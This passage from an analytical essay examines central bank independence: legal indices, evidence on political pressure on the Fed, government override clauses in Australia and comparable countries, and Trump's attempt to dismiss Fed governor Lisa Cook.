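That answer is sound about averages, but it leaves out recessions. Somebody still has to decide how much of each shock to offset, and the long-run average does little to help people who lose their jobs in a recession. Debelle and Fischer assumed that this short-run choice exists, and said that every central bank did too. Tucker also admits that the distributional effects are uncomfortable and suggests that elected politicians should measure them and use taxes and spending to reduce them.

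### Whose interests independence protects

Morris compares independent central banks with bills of rights, since both put some decisions beyond the reach of a majority. A bill of rights protects minorities that lack political power, but Morris thinks an independent central bank mainly protects finance and the owners of capital, who already have plenty of it, and so needs a stronger justification. Lohmann valued the political penalty for interfering with a central bank because it makes commitments believable. Morris fears that the same penalty can shut down debate about whether the policy is right, and asks why economists of the 1990s should bind their successors.

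Independence can also help politicians avoid blame. In 2003 John Howard, then Australia's prime minister, took credit for making the central bank independent but told a journalist, "I'm not here to explain the Reserve Bank's decision". Voters who dislike a rate rise may then have nobody to hold responsible. If politicians give up control partly for this reason, their support for independence is weaker evidence that it benefits the public.

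The comparison with bills of rights leaves out some of the people whom inflation hurts. Workers whose pay lags behind prices and pensioners on fixed incomes lose from it too, and Morris accepts that a high cost of living can affect everyone. Leaving interest rates low also creates winners and losers. The distributional argument is therefore a reason for elected politicians to decide priorities, but it does not show that they would treat the losers more fairly if they set interest rates themselves.

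Morris opposes giving politicians full control of monetary policy because they might abuse it. Morris would keep the central bank independent but let the government overrule it through a demanding public procedure. Morris would also create a committee of the prime minister, the treasurer and the central bank governor to make joint decisions about monetary policy and public finances. This committee is hard to reconcile with the first proposal, because a prime minister with a permanent seat could press for lower rates at any meeting, without the visible act that an override requires and that voters can punish.

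Two other proposals would make interest rates matter less. The government could require people to save more when inflation was high, an idea John Maynard Keynes suggested in 1940. People would spend less but keep their money, and the rule could exempt the poor and include rich people without mortgages. The government could also guarantee a minimum-wage job to anyone who lost work. A central bank would then face fewer painful choices, and Morris thinks leaving them to unelected officials would be easier to justify. Both proposals would be large political projects, and Morris only sketches them.

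### The constitutional defence of independence

*In Defense of Central Bank Independence against its Enthusiasts* (González-Páramo, 2024) treats time inconsistency as the basic economic reason for independence. *Central Banking and the Rule of Law* (Tucker, 2020) argues that economics alone cannot justify so much unelected power and offers a constitutional reason. Unexpected inflation works like a tax on people who hold government debt, because it reduces the debt's real value. Legislatures fought for centuries to stop monarchs from taxing without their consent. A president or prime minister who controlled the money supply could use inflation to tax without that consent, so Tucker concludes that "the last people who should hold the monetary power are the elected executive".

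Morris asks why unelected officials should have a power of taxation if elected ones should not, especially since higher interest rates can increase banks' profits. He reports the usual answer, that the two groups have different motives. A minister can win votes by spending the proceeds of inflation, while central bankers gain nothing comparable from banks' profits and care more about their professional reputations. Tucker also relies on reputation, arguing that central bankers keep to a mandate because they want the esteem of the public and their peers, and that this works only in a society that still respects public service.

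Tucker's defence leaves the legislature in charge. It can rewrite or withdraw the central bank's mandate, except in the case of the ECB. The bank answers to legislators for how it pursues its goal, and legislators answer to voters for choosing that goal and keeping the arrangement. The goal must be clear enough for people to check, because a vague promise hardly binds anyone. Legislators must also understand it. Tucker expects they could explain an inflation target to a voter, but doubts they could explain the equilibrium real interest rate, a theoretical quantity on which most interest rate formulas depend. They might also be unable to explain a law that fixed a value for χ, although such a law would address Morris's complaint about vague mandates.

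Tucker and Morris therefore disagree most about ministers. Morris trusts a minister who has to defend an override in Parliament, while Tucker wants ministers kept away from the money supply. The case for keeping them away is stronger if politicians would be too impatient to wait for the benefits of independence. Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli (2025) found in *Long run inflation* that greater independence affects inflation much more in the long run than in the short run, so a government that made its central bank independent might leave office before most of the benefit arrived.

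## Does legal independence itself keep inflation low?

Arguments for protecting a central bank by law assume that the law changes how the bank behaves. If the law does this by itself, it makes sense to entrench it as firmly as the euro countries did. Lohmann argues that a law works only where somebody would punish a government for breaking it. A third possibility is that countries with strong opposition to inflation would have had low inflation under any law, in which case leaving the final decision to elected governments would be less risky.

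### Scoring independence

Most researchers measure a central bank's independence by scoring each relevant provision of the law that governs it. A long term for the governor scores higher than a short one, and a ban on lending to the government scores higher than a loose limit. The weighted average of these scores is the bank's legal independence. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti published the best-known index of this kind in 1992.

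*Revisiting Central Bank Independence in the World* (Garriga, 2025) scores 192 countries from 1970 to 2023 on the independence of central bank personnel, the bank's objectives, how it makes policy, and limits on its lending. *Notes on the Central Bank Independence* (Romelli, 2024) covers 155 countries and goes back as far as 1923. Romelli's index has 42 criteria, according to the QoG Institute, a Swedish research centre that distributes the data. The criteria include the bank's control over its own finances.

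By these measures, central banks have become much more independent. Romelli found that 35 reforms after 2016 increased legal independence and only 7 reduced it, although Garriga stresses that many countries have weakened their central banks in the past two decades. The scores also depend on who assigns them. Eijffinger and de Haan found in *Central Bank Independence and Accountability* that indices based on the 1992 original still rate some central banks very differently.

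A statute may also be a poor guide to practice, so Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti counted how often each country changed its central bank governor. A government that replaces the governor every year or two probably controls monetary policy regardless of the law. But a governor who always obeys may keep the job for decades, and some governors leave for nonpolitical reasons. Bolhuis and colleagues tried to address the second problem by identifying which of 132 changes of governor were politically motivated.

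The Fed shows how far law and practice can diverge. One ranking for 1955 to 1988 put it third among 16 central banks in developed countries. Recent rankings put it in the bottom half worldwide, because other countries strengthened their laws while its formal protections hardly changed. This relative decline has so far had no visible effect on American monetary policy.

### The correlation and its critics

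Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, compared 16 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Their best-known chart, reproduced in Macmillan's *Inflation and Central-Bank Independence*, plots each country's central bank independence against its average inflation from 1955 to 1988. Countries with more independent central banks tended to have lower and steadier inflation. Alesina and Summers found little evidence that independence affected growth, unemployment or real interest rates, so lower inflation seemed to have no economic downside.

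The baseline model predicts part of this, because its average output is the same whoever controls monetary policy. But it also predicts that Rogoff's conservative banker will make output less steady. With the round numbers used earlier, output swings are 50% larger under a banker with ε = 2 than under one who shares society's preferences. Alesina and Summers found no clear sign of larger swings. Politicians who control interest rates may cause their own swings around elections, which would hide the difference. Sixteen countries may also be too few to reveal it.

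Some of the early studies also combined years of fixed and floating exchange rates, a problem that the Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* raises. A country that fixes its currency to the dollar has to roughly follow American monetary policy, even if its statute requires the central bank to keep prices stable. The years from 1955 to 1988 include long periods of both systems. *Central bank independence and inflation performance* found that the exchange rate system, the structure of the labour market and the central bank's regulatory duties also helped explain why inflation differed between countries.

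Newer data let researchers compare a country before and after a reform. Masciandaro and Romelli (2018), in *Beyond the Central Bank Independence Veil*, used indices that change with the law to follow 65 countries from 1972 to 2014. An analysis by European Central Bank staff, reprinted in Crowdfund Insider's *ECB Official Argues For Central Bank Independence*, found that reforms increasing independence reduced inflation most in democracies, in countries with flexible exchange rates, and where the central bank had no formal monetary policy target.

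Comparing inflation in the same country before and after a reform controls for lasting differences between countries, such as geography, but not for the reasons behind the reform. Countries often reform their central banks after a period of high inflation. Unusually high inflation tends to fall eventually, so a drop after the reform might have happened without the new law.

In *Independence of the central bank*, Issing (2026) judges that events largely confirmed the early studies. Many governments made their central banks independent around 1990, and inflation was low afterwards, except when prices rose sharply after 2020. Those rises also affected countries with very independent central banks. Legal independence may protect a country from inflation that politicians want, but it protects less against an energy shock or a central bank's own misjudgement.

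### Posen's objection

The correlation could also have a common cause. Posen (1995) argued in *Declarations Are Not Enough* that independent central banks and low inflation both result from a financial sector that opposes inflation. He cites evidence that unexpected inflation lowered the share prices of American banks between 1962 and 1985. Bankers also advise governments on monetary policy and supply candidates for central bank posts. When bankers are united and influential, a government is more likely to make the central bank independent and to leave it alone while high interest rates are putting people out of work. The central bank needs their support for as long as it is bringing inflation down.

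To test the argument, Posen needed a measure of the financial sector's opposition to inflation and combined four features of a country:

- Banks that both lend and deal in securities have more similar interests, which makes it easier for them to lobby together.
- A central bank that does not supervise commercial banks gives them fewer other things to quarrel with it about.
- A legislature with few parties is easier for a national lobby to influence than one full of small parties with local concerns.
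- A federal system gives private groups more ways to influence how officials carry out policy.

Posen applied this measure to 17 OECD countries from 1950 to 1989, then added 15 developing countries from 1960 onward. He concluded that differences in financial opposition to inflation produced the differences in central bank independence. He still thought the law mattered, because bankers cannot negotiate the price level with a government directly and so need a central bank with the expertise and legal powers to act. In his account, political support and legal independence achieve price stability only together.

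One weakness of Posen's measure is that its components may affect inflation in other ways. Federalism is the clearest case. In Germany, the federal government had to bargain with the states before it could change the Bundesbank law. A federal system can therefore make it harder to override the central bank even if bankers have no influence, and the measure would count this as financial opposition to inflation.

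Evidence from poorer countries is mixed. Posen cites work by Cukierman and colleagues finding that legal independence did not predict inflation in developing countries, because some governments pursued inflationary policies regardless of the statute. Posen's own results suggest that it does in some circumstances. Researchers at Michigan State University report that laws protecting central banks have helped reduce inflation and restrict central bank lending to the government even in authoritarian countries. This counts against the view that the law merely records existing support for independence, since bankers and voters presumably have less power to defend a central bank in those countries. A legal limit on lending may still restrain officials who would rather not break an explicit rule.

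A cleaner test would need countries that made their central banks more independent for reasons unrelated to domestic opinion. Reforms linked to an IMF loan are fairly close to this, because the pressure for them comes partly from abroad. But a government that borrows from the IMF usually promises to cut its deficit too, which can also reduce inflation.

### Pressure that leaves the law unchanged

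*Political Pressure on Central Banks* (Binder 2021) used country reports on 118 central banks from 2010 to 2018 to record when politicians reportedly pressed a bank and whether it gave way or resisted. About 10% of the banks faced pressure in an average year, nearly always to loosen policy. Even banks with strong legal independence often faced it, though politicians would gain little by pressing them if the law were enough.

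Binder found higher inflation where there was pressure. This does not prove that pressure caused the inflation, since a government short of money may press its central bank while also pushing up prices by overspending. Reports also miss whatever politicians say in private. Binder (2024) points out that politicians have recently interfered with central banks without changing the law, which an index based on statutes cannot detect.

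Drechsel collected White House schedules that record private contacts with the Fed, but a president may call the Fed for advice in a recession without pressing it to do anything. Drechsel therefore used a vector autoregression, a set of equations that relates each variable to the past values of all of them. The variables included interest rates, prices, output and the number of contacts with the Fed. Drechsel looked for shocks that raised the number of contacts, lowered interest rates and raised prices. Drechsel also assumed that such a shock explained more of the jump in contacts in late 1971 than all other causes combined.

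Votes on the Fed's rate-setting committee support Drechsel's reading of that year. Between Burns's appointment and Nixon's re-election in November 1972, members cast 22 dissenting votes, 20 of them for tighter policy than the committee chose. From then until Nixon resigned, 12 of 17 dissents were for easier policy. Before the election, Burns was apparently pushing for lower rates than many colleagues wanted.

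According to the estimates, ten extra contacts in a quarter lower short-term interest rates by about one percentage point and leave prices about 4% higher after several years. Output does not rise, although it does after an ordinary interest rate cut. Drechsel attributes this to newspapers reporting the pressure, which leads people to expect more inflation.

Drechsel's method assumes an initial rise in prices. The finding is that prices go on rising for years, and even this depends heavily on an assumption about 1971. Without that assumption, the estimated effect on prices is close to zero after three quarters. The estimates are also imprecise.

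Drechsel's data also show that political contact with the Fed can vary widely under similar laws. Nixon contacted Fed officials far more often than Clinton did, although the Fed's formal protection from the White House was much the same under both. A legal index would therefore give the Fed similar scores in both periods.

### How markets react

Counting private meetings would miss most of the pressure from Donald Trump, who had only 9 recorded contacts with the Fed's chair in his first term but repeatedly criticised the Fed on Twitter. Bianchi, Kind and Kung (2019), in *Threats to Central Bank Independence*, studied these tweets using federal funds futures, contracts whose value depends on the Fed's interest rate in a particular month. They compared prices just before each tweet with prices at least five minutes later. If traders had thought the Fed was immune to political pressure, the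 tweets should not have affected these prices.

The average tweet lowered the expected interest rate by 0.26 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), equivalent to a rise of about one percentage point in the probability of a quarter-point cut. The effect was larger for more distant months, reaching 0.64 basis points. The average fall over a whole day was 2.15 basis points, perhaps because traders took time to react, but other news could also have affected rates over the longer period.

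Bianchi and colleagues estimated that the Fed's actual policy also became looser after the tweets. Share prices rose within minutes of the tweets, which suggests that the tweets did not reveal bad news about the economy that would justify lower rates anyway, since such news should have lowered share prices. However, the study covers only one unusual president, and a change in what traders expect does not prove that Fed officials gave way.

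Public criticism can also fail to change Fed policy. Policy did not visibly change when John Robson, a deputy Treasury secretary under George H. W. Bush, criticised the Fed. Based on transcripts of Fed meetings, Bianchi and colleagues suggest that officials may have resisted partly to look independent.

Baretti, Collodel and Zacché (2026) examined a much longer period in *Jawboning the Fed*. They used three language models to identify attempts by serving American politicians to influence the Fed in nearly 12,000 Reuters articles from 1988 to 2025, and kept only classifications on which at least two models agreed. This left 579 calls for looser policy and 87 for tighter policy. The majority classification matched that of three human readers about 81% of the time. Most errors were neutral articles classified as pressure, which would tend to make the estimated effect too small.

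Each call for looser policy lowered the interest rate that traders expected for the current month by 0.91 basis points. This raised the implied probability of a quarter-point cut by almost four percentage points. The effect shrank for later months and was undetectable more than three months ahead. Long-term inflation expectations did not rise, so traders seem to have expected slightly lower rates soon without losing confidence in the Fed's control of inflation. Calls for tighter policy had no clear effect, but there were too few to estimate it precisely.

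Leaving out Trump's two presidencies raised the estimate to 1.58 basis points. Traders may react less to criticism when they hear it almost every day. Baretti and colleagues also describe research on Trump's second term by Frankovic and Karau, who found that expected interest rates fell as before, but share prices also fell, gold rose and markets became more volatile. This suggests that investors had begun to see the United States as riskier.

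The main difficulty is that politicians tend to ask for lower rates when the economy is weak and the Fed might cut them anyway. To check this, Baretti and colleagues compared periods when the president's party had appointed a majority of the Fed's board with periods when it had not. Calls for looser policy had more than twice the effect when it had. A weak economy justifies the same rate cut whoever appointed the governors, so traders apparently expected a friendly board to be more responsive to these calls. The comparison isn't perfect, because a president often needs years to appoint a majority, and other conditions may have changed by then.

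These market studies measure only surprises. If traders already expect a president to press the Fed and the Fed to give way, a new demand will barely move prices. The studies also all cover one country with a fairly stable statute. They are good evidence that the law does not fully protect the Fed, but they cannot show how much more the Fed would have conceded without it.

The problem also occurs outside the United States. Baretti and colleagues cite studies of the Bundesbank, the Czech National Bank and the early European Central Bank in which political demands correlated with later policy decisions. The Bundesbank and the European Central Bank have been among the most admired and most firmly protected central banks.

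### What a statute can add

Statutes probably help, but their effect depends on who is prepared to defend them. Eijffinger and de Haan call legal independence necessary but not sufficient for independence in practice. The American record suggests that a high legal score may not be necessary, since the Fed has kept considerable independence under an old statute that now ranks poorly. The opinion of organised groups may matter most. The general public often wants lower interest rates, while bankers have the knowledge and access to object when a government interferes.

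A simple formula can illustrate what drafters can and cannot do. It is not a published result. Suppose that the override cost is

c = d + va

where *d* is the delay and trouble of the legal procedure, *a* is the penalty that voters, banks and others would impose for an override they noticed, and *v* is the probability that they notice. A statute can increase *d* by requiring more votes, and *v* by requiring the government to publish its reasons. It has little influence on *a*.

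In the earlier example, a government gained 0.50 by breaking a promise of zero inflation in a year without a shock. Let *d* be 0.1. In a country where *a* is 0.6, a publication requirement that raises *v* from one half to 1 would raise *c* from 0.4 to 0.7, which is enough to make the government keep its promise. Where *a* is only 0.2, the same requirement would raise *c* from 0.2 to 0.3, and the government would still break the promise. Drafters could try to make up the difference with a more demanding procedure, but a government that expects no punishment can ignore it.

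A higher *c* also doesn't make it harder for politicians to apply pressure privately, such as by telephone. If a law makes formal overrides harder, they may put more effort into private pressure instead. SUERF's *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline* notes that governments in many countries have gained influence over monetary policy by dismissing governors before their terms ended. The bank may also cooperate. Issing, quoted by Eijffinger and de Haan, warned in 2013 that a central bank facing strong political opposition might give up its independence in practice to preserve it in law. Such accommodation would leave the statute and the bank's legal score unchanged.

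By extrapolation, a treaty could make an AI enforcer very hard to override and still leave it open to influence. A state that wanted to avoid sanctions might pressure the engineers who maintain the system or the inspectors who supply its data, instead of trying to use the override clause.

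## Do override clauses weaken the central banks that have them?

If the law rules out an open override, politicians may press the central bank in private. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom have each written an open override into their central bank laws, with conditions that discourage governments from using it. Each clause is in effect an attempt to set the override cost, *c*. Critics reply that such a power invites interference even if nobody uses it, and in 2023 the Australian government tried to repeal its clause for that reason.

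### Section 11 step by step

Section 11 of Australia's *Reserve Bank Act 1959* applies when the government and a board of the Reserve Bank of Australia (RBA) disagree about whether a policy is "directed to the greatest advantage of the people of Australia". The Federal Register of Legislation's version, in force since 1 March 2025, lays down this procedure:

1. The treasurer, who is the finance minister, and the board try to reach agreement.
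2. If they fail, the board must at once give the treasurer a statement about the disputed matter.
3. The treasurer may then make a recommendation to the governor-general, who represents the monarch and acts on ministers' advice. The governor-general may issue an order that decides the bank's policy.
4. The treasurer informs the board of the policy and tells it that the government accepts responsibility.
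5. The board carries out the policy, and goes on doing so for as long as the order requires.
6. Within 15 sitting days, the treasurer must lay three documents before each House of Parliament: the order, the government's statement about the disagreement, and the board's statement.

Section 11 doesn't require the treasurer to show that there is an emergency or Parliament to approve the order, and it sets no expiry date. The fourth and sixth steps create most of the political risk for the government. A government that has formally accepted responsibility can't blame the bank if prices rise, and experts can read both arguments and judge whether the government had a good excuse. Lohmann's idea of an excused defection depends on an audience that can do this. Morris adds that the third step gives the cabinet a chance to stop a treasurer it disagrees with.

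The reasons may come late, however, because Parliament sits for a few weeks at a time and 15 sitting days can stretch over months. People would notice a change in interest rates immediately, but section 11 would let the government wait before publishing the bank's objections.

The ground for an override is also broader than the bank's mandate. The Monetary Policy Board, which has set interest rates since March 2025, must pursue price stability and full employment. Section 11 still refers to "the greatest advantage of the people of Australia", a phrase that was also in the previous board's mandate. Read literally, section 11 would let a treasurer overrule the board while accepting that it was following its mandate. The Act now gives board members "complete discretion" and frees them from direction by anyone, including the government, but only "subject to this Act", so the override still applies.

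### A power that no government has used

The idea behind section 11 dates from the Great Depression. Ted Theodore, then treasurer, wanted to stimulate the economy, but the Commonwealth Bank, then the central bank, refused to lend the government the money, and the government had no way to overrule it. A royal commission later in the 1930s found that the federal parliament was ultimately responsible for monetary policy, according to Independent Australia, a news and opinion site.

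Under a 1945 law, if the government and the bank could not agree, the treasurer could inform the bank that the government accepted responsibility for the policy it wanted. *Hijacking Australian banking* (2024), a pamphlet by the minor Citizens Party, quotes this clause and complains that a 1951 law made the power much harder to use. If that is right, Parliament raised *c* deliberately while keeping the government's final authority. In 1959 Senator William Spooner defended the present clause by saying that a government should disagree with the bank only in front of Parliament, "so that all may see the effect of it".

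No government has ever issued an order under section 11, but the bank came close to starting the procedure in 1960. *Treasurer must wield power, rein in the RBA*, an article by the journalist Brian Toohey on the website Pearls and Irritations, describes the dispute. The bank's governor, H. C. "Nugget" Coombs, wanted to raise interest rates to restrain inflation, and the treasurer, Harold Holt, refused to let him. The bank considered using the procedure for resolving differences but decided against it, and Holt accepted the increase later that year. Toohey counts this as the only time the power was used, but by his own account neither side invoked it. Holt may not have needed section 11, because another law let the bank control interest rates only with the treasurer's approval.

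Paul Keating, a former treasurer and prime minister, says he once threatened to use the override power because he wanted the RBA to raise interest rates to control inflation. He thinks the threat worked, according to Morris, who takes the story from a 2023 article. The models in earlier sections mostly concern a government that wants more inflation than its central bank does, but Keating's threat, if he remembers it accurately, was meant to reduce inflation. Morris also reports that John Howard, another former prime minister, threatened to use the power to make banks lend in a particular way.

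Governments also had informal influence. Stutchbury (2024), in a paper for an RBA conference, compares two announcements of the same interest rate cut, made while Keating was treasurer. The bank implied that its board had decided independently, but Keating announced that "it has been decided to ease monetary policy" after consultations he had held with the bank. A treasurer who could get results by consulting the bank had little reason to go through the override's six public steps.

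### The attempt to repeal it

Two official documents defended section 11 before the recent dispute. In 1981 a committee of inquiry into the financial system, chaired by Sir Keith Campbell, concluded that making the bank fully independent would replace political discretion with bureaucratic discretion, and recommended no change. In 1996 Howard's government and the RBA issued a joint statement recognising the bank's independence. They called the section 11 procedures "politically demanding" and argued that this reinforced that independence.

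*An RBA fit for the future* (2023), an independent review, reached the opposite conclusion. It recommended repealing the override because no government had used it, and because a government might use it, or threaten to, in a way that undermined monetary policy. Jim Chalmers, the Labor treasurer who had commissioned the review, agreed and introduced a bill in November 2023.

Gordon de Brouwer, one of the reviewers, gave further reasons to a Senate committee, which summarises them in *Views on the bill* (2024). He argued that similar countries had no such power over their central banks. Parliament could still overrule the RBA by passing a law, and he thought this better than a direct confrontation between ministers and the bank.

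The review also cited evidence that countries whose governments intervened in monetary policy had higher inflation, according to the committee's *Introduction* to its report. That is a reason to fear frequent overrides, but it is much weaker evidence against a power that nobody has used, unless having the power makes other kinds of intervention more likely. The Citizens Party told the committee that a paper the review cited in support of repeal warned against assuming that more independence is always better.

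Central Banking's *Politicians must be able to overrule RBA, say ex-governors* reported that two former governors, Ian Macfarlane and Bernie Fraser, opposed repeal and argued that the government should keep the power. The *Coalition Senators' Dissenting Report*, by members of the conservative opposition in the Australian Parliament, includes much of Macfarlane's evidence. He expected section 11 to be useful in a "once or twice-a-century situation" when the bank and the government could not reconcile a major difference. Without it, he thought, Parliament would rush through an inferior law during a crisis. Peter Costello, treasurer for 11 years under Howard, also opposed repeal and agreed that a replacement might lack the existing restrictions, such as the duty to publish both sides' positions.

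Macfarlane also argued that section 11 protects the bank from attempts to influence its monthly decisions. Richard Denniss, of the Australia Institute think tank, warned that ministers without a transparent procedure might put pressure on board members instead. Neither explained in detail how the protection works. Presumably a governor whom a minister pressures in private can answer that the law provides a public procedure. But Holt and Keating both influenced policy while that procedure existed, so the protection is at best partial.

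Others argued that an elected government should have the last word, a view Morris later developed. Michele Bullock, the serving governor, was "agnostic". She regarded the bank as already independent, but was unsure what would happen legally if, after repeal, it and the government could not agree. The bank's general counsel expected that in that case the government would decide whether the matter was serious enough for a new law.

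Requiring a law, as de Brouwer preferred, would have raised *c* substantially in ordinary times, because Australian governments seldom control the Senate and a treasurer would usually need votes from other parties. In an emergency those votes might come quickly, which would make Macfarlane's fear of a hurried law more realistic. Repeal would therefore have raised *c* most in routine disputes, when the existing procedure was probably already sufficient.

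The Greens, a left-wing party, called repealing the override "fundamentally anti-democratic" from the start, according to The Canberra Times' *RBA rate calls still face potential parliament veto*. The Coalition first broadly welcomed the review, then opposed repeal. Labor had no Senate majority, so it dropped the repeal. The *Treasury Laws Amendment (Reserve Bank Reforms) Act 2024* left the override in place. It removed only the first subsection of section 11, which had required the bank to keep the government informed, and moved that duty to a new section 11A.

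### Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom

Canada's directive power also came out of a conflict that the law provided no procedure for resolving. In 1961 the Diefenbaker government wanted lower interest rates but could not order the Bank of Canada to loosen its policy, so it tried to remove the bank's governor, James Coyne.

The Coyne affair supports Macfarlane's prediction that a government without a procedure will improvise. It also supports de Brouwer, because the Canadian Senate, which the government did not control, blocked the improvised law. The directive power has not entirely separated policy from the governor's job, because people expect a governor who receives a directive to resign.

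New Zealand's override clause lets the government change the central bank's goal but not its instruments. Section 12 of the 1989 Act (copy hosted by interest.co.nz) let the government order the bank to pursue an economic objective other than stable prices for up to 12 months. The bank's existing targets then lapsed, and the minister and the governor had 30 days to agree on new ones. The *Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 2021* keeps this power but treats the order as secondary legislation, which the House of Representatives can disallow.

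Both New Zealand laws also deal with a less direct kind of override. The minister may direct the bank to buy or sell foreign currency to influence the exchange rate, and under the 2021 Act may delay publishing the direction. If the bank considers the direction to be in conflict with its economic objective, it can refuse to comply until the government openly changes the objective. A minister therefore can't use currency trading to bypass the override procedure. By extrapolation, the operators of an AI enforcer could have a similar right to refuse any technical instruction that would change its findings, unless the instruction came through the public override procedure.

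A 1946 law gave the British Treasury a general power to direct the Bank of England. The *Bank of England Act 1998* excluded monetary policy from that power, and section 19 of the Act gave the Treasury a much narrower power over monetary policy instead. An order under section 19 can also change the rules of the Monetary Policy Committee, and it takes effect before Parliament votes.

| Clause | Who may act | Ground | Duration | Publicity |
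|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, section 11 | Governor-general, on the treasurer's recommendation and ministers' advice | Disagreement over whether a policy is to the people's greatest advantage | No limit stated | Order and both sides' statements go to each House within 15 sitting days |
| Canada, section 14 | Finance minister, with cabinet approval | Difference of opinion about monetary policy | Period named in the directive | Immediate publication; directive goes to Parliament within 15 days if it is sitting |
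| New Zealand, 1989 Act | Governor-general, on the minister's advice | None stated | Up to 12 months, renewable | Publication and presentation to the House as soon as practicable |
| New Zealand, 2021 Act | Governor-general, on the minister's advice | None stated | Up to 12 months, renewable | Publication and presentation to the House, which may disallow the order |
| United Kingdom, section 19 | Treasury, after consulting the Bank's governor | Public interest and extreme economic circumstances | Three months at most | Order goes to Parliament and lapses after 28 days unless both Houses approve it |

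Only the Australian clause guarantees that the public will see the central bank's case. The *Bank of Canada Act* requires a directive to be specific and public, but section 14 does not itself require the minister to publish reasons. The British clause is the most demanding in other respects, with strict grounds for its use, a parliamentary vote and a short time limit. No country combines these restrictions with Australia's duty to publish both sides' arguments, although a legislature could.

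None of the clauses imposes a long delay before an override takes effect, although Kydland and Prescott wanted such a delay for changes to monetary rules, so a government could use any of them to surprise people who had already agreed their wages. The clauses therefore rely largely on audience costs, as Lohmann's theory would suggest.

The table also casts doubt on an argument for repealing Australia's override. An Australian Treasury official told the Senate committee that Japan, New Zealand, Sweden, the United States and the European Union had no executive override. New Zealand does have one, though it works through the bank's objective. Britain and Canada, whose political systems closely resemble Australia's, also have overrides. In New Zealand and Britain, the law that made the central bank more independent also included the override, so legislators there evidently thought the two compatible.

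### Deterrent or dead letter?

The economist John Quiggin, in *Chalmers is more in touch with the economy than the RBA* (2024), calls the treasurer's power to override the RBA "effectively a dead letter". He thinks it was a real though drastic option before the early 1990s, when inflation targeting greatly strengthened central banks. The academic Alex Millmow argues in The Conversation's *Jim Chalmers wants a truly independent RBA* that even an unused power shows the board that it cannot completely defy an elected government.

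An override clause isn't necessarily harmless to a central bank's independence just because no government has used it. The clause would go unused if it led the bank to accommodate the government, but also if using it would hurt the government too much for the clause to influence the bank.

The record is also short for a power like section 11, which is meant for rare conflicts. If a conflict serious enough for an override arose once a century on average, with the same chance every year, the probability of seeing none in the 66 years since the RBA began work in 1960 would be about 52%. At twice a century, it would be about 27%. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why the review's observation that nobody had used the power does little to refute Macfarlane.

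Testimony from officials is more informative. Macfarlane recalled that senior people at the bank talked about section 11 a lot and that it was "definitely on people's minds". Keating's account of his threat and the bank's decision in 1960 to consider the procedure also suggest that the clause mattered in practice. The 1960 episode suggests that the clause can restrain a government too, because the bank could have forced Holt to choose between giving way and defending his position in public.

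Some of this evidence also supports the critics. A threat made in private avoids the publicity that is supposed to make section 11 safe. Keating's threat is an example of what the review feared, even if he was asking for lower inflation. The review's two main objections, that the power is irrelevant and that governments can use it to pressure the bank, are also hard to combine. Repealing an irrelevant power protects nobody, and if governments can use the power to apply pressure, it is relevant even if they have not used it publicly.

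Governments may also leave an override unused because they have easier ways to change policy. New Zealand's minister can issue new operational objectives to the bank's monetary policy committee at any time. Parliament can also amend the law, as it did in 2023 to remove the bank's employment objective, the Reserve Bank of New Zealand explains. A temporary override order would mainly help a government escape an existing commitment, which is a different purpose from that of a permanent change made openly by a new majority.

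Chalmers's willingness to give up the power is ambiguous as well. He may have expected never to need it. But a treasurer who can overrule the bank is partly responsible for every unpopular rate increase, and people can ask why he allowed it. In 2023 Toohey was publicly urging Chalmers to use section 11 against the bank's increases, and repeal would have let Chalmers reply that he had no power to stop them.

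The two readings probably fit different periods. In the bank's early decades, treasurers had enough informal influence that they seldom needed a formal order. After the 1990s, both sides agreed on an inflation target, so they had less to disagree about. Macfarlane's evidence suggests that the override power still affected how officials thought, but perhaps not their routine monthly decisions.

In Lohmann's model, the threat of an override makes little difference to average results if it matters only once or twice a century. In the earlier illustration, with each period lasting a year, that frequency corresponds to a *c* of roughly 1.4 to 1.7, and the expected loss is within 0.01 of what it would be if nobody could override the bank. The argument for keeping section 11 therefore depends mainly on rare disasters that the model describes poorly. By the same reasoning, keeping it should do little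 harm in normal years.

### What the inflation records can show

All four countries adopted inflation targets between 1990 and 1993, and inflation stayed fairly low in each for most of the next three decades. This refutes the strongest objection to override clauses, that nobody will believe a central bank whose government has one. Costello told the Senate committee that in years of meetings at the IMF and other international bodies, nobody had cited section 11 as evidence that the RBA lacked independence. He was defending a power he had chosen to keep, but the RBA's record is consistent with what he said.

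The records can't show that the clauses helped. Australia had essentially the same section 11 during both the high inflation of the 1970s and the low inflation after the early 1990s, so the clause by itself explains neither. British inflation had already fallen before the 1998 Act. Sweden, which the Australian Treasury listed among the countries without an executive override, adopted an inflation target in 1993 and also had low inflation. The developed world's move to inflation targets and lower inflation could account for much of what these countries have in common.

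Comparing average inflation in four or five countries could also miss a small effect, such as investors demanding slightly higher interest rates on long-term Australian bonds because of section 11. The repeal attempt offers a more precise test. Investors learned in April 2023 that the government planned to remove the override, and in 2024 that it would stay. Researchers could compare bond prices and inflation expectations just before and after each announcement, as Bianchi and colleagues did with Trump's tweets. If the clause seriously weakened the bank, expected inflation should have fallen after the first announcement and risen after the second, unless investors had already guessed the outcome.

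All four countries also have competitive elections and independent newspapers, so their records are a poor guide to how the same clauses would work in a country without the audiences Lohmann describes.

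## What happens when politicians use dismissal and appointments instead

An override clause makes a government defend its decision in public. A government that wants to avoid this can try to change the members of the central bank's board, because new members may choose the policy it wants without being told to. American presidents have no formal power to direct the Fed, so they rely mainly on persuasion, appointments and dismissals. Turkey's president has used dismissals far more freely.

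### The attempt to dismiss Lisa Cook

Donald Trump repeatedly demanded lower interest rates in 2025. On 20 August, William Pulte, who heads a federal housing agency, published a letter accusing Fed governor Lisa Cook of mortgage fraud. It alleged that in 2021, before she joined the Fed, Cook had claimed two homes at once as her principal residence to get better loan terms. Cook denies committing fraud. According to the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), Trump called for her resignation on social media less than 30 minutes after Pulte posted the letter. Five days later he wrote to Cook that he was removing her for cause.

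No president had tried to fire a Fed governor before Trump tried to fire Cook. Joe Biden had appointed Cook to a term that lasts until 2038, so her removal would have given Trump a seat to fill. Cook sued, and in September a district judge ordered that she could stay in office while the case continued. The judge held that "cause" covered only an official's conduct in office, and that Cook should have had notice and a hearing first. An appeals court left the order in place, and the government asked the Supreme Court to suspend it.

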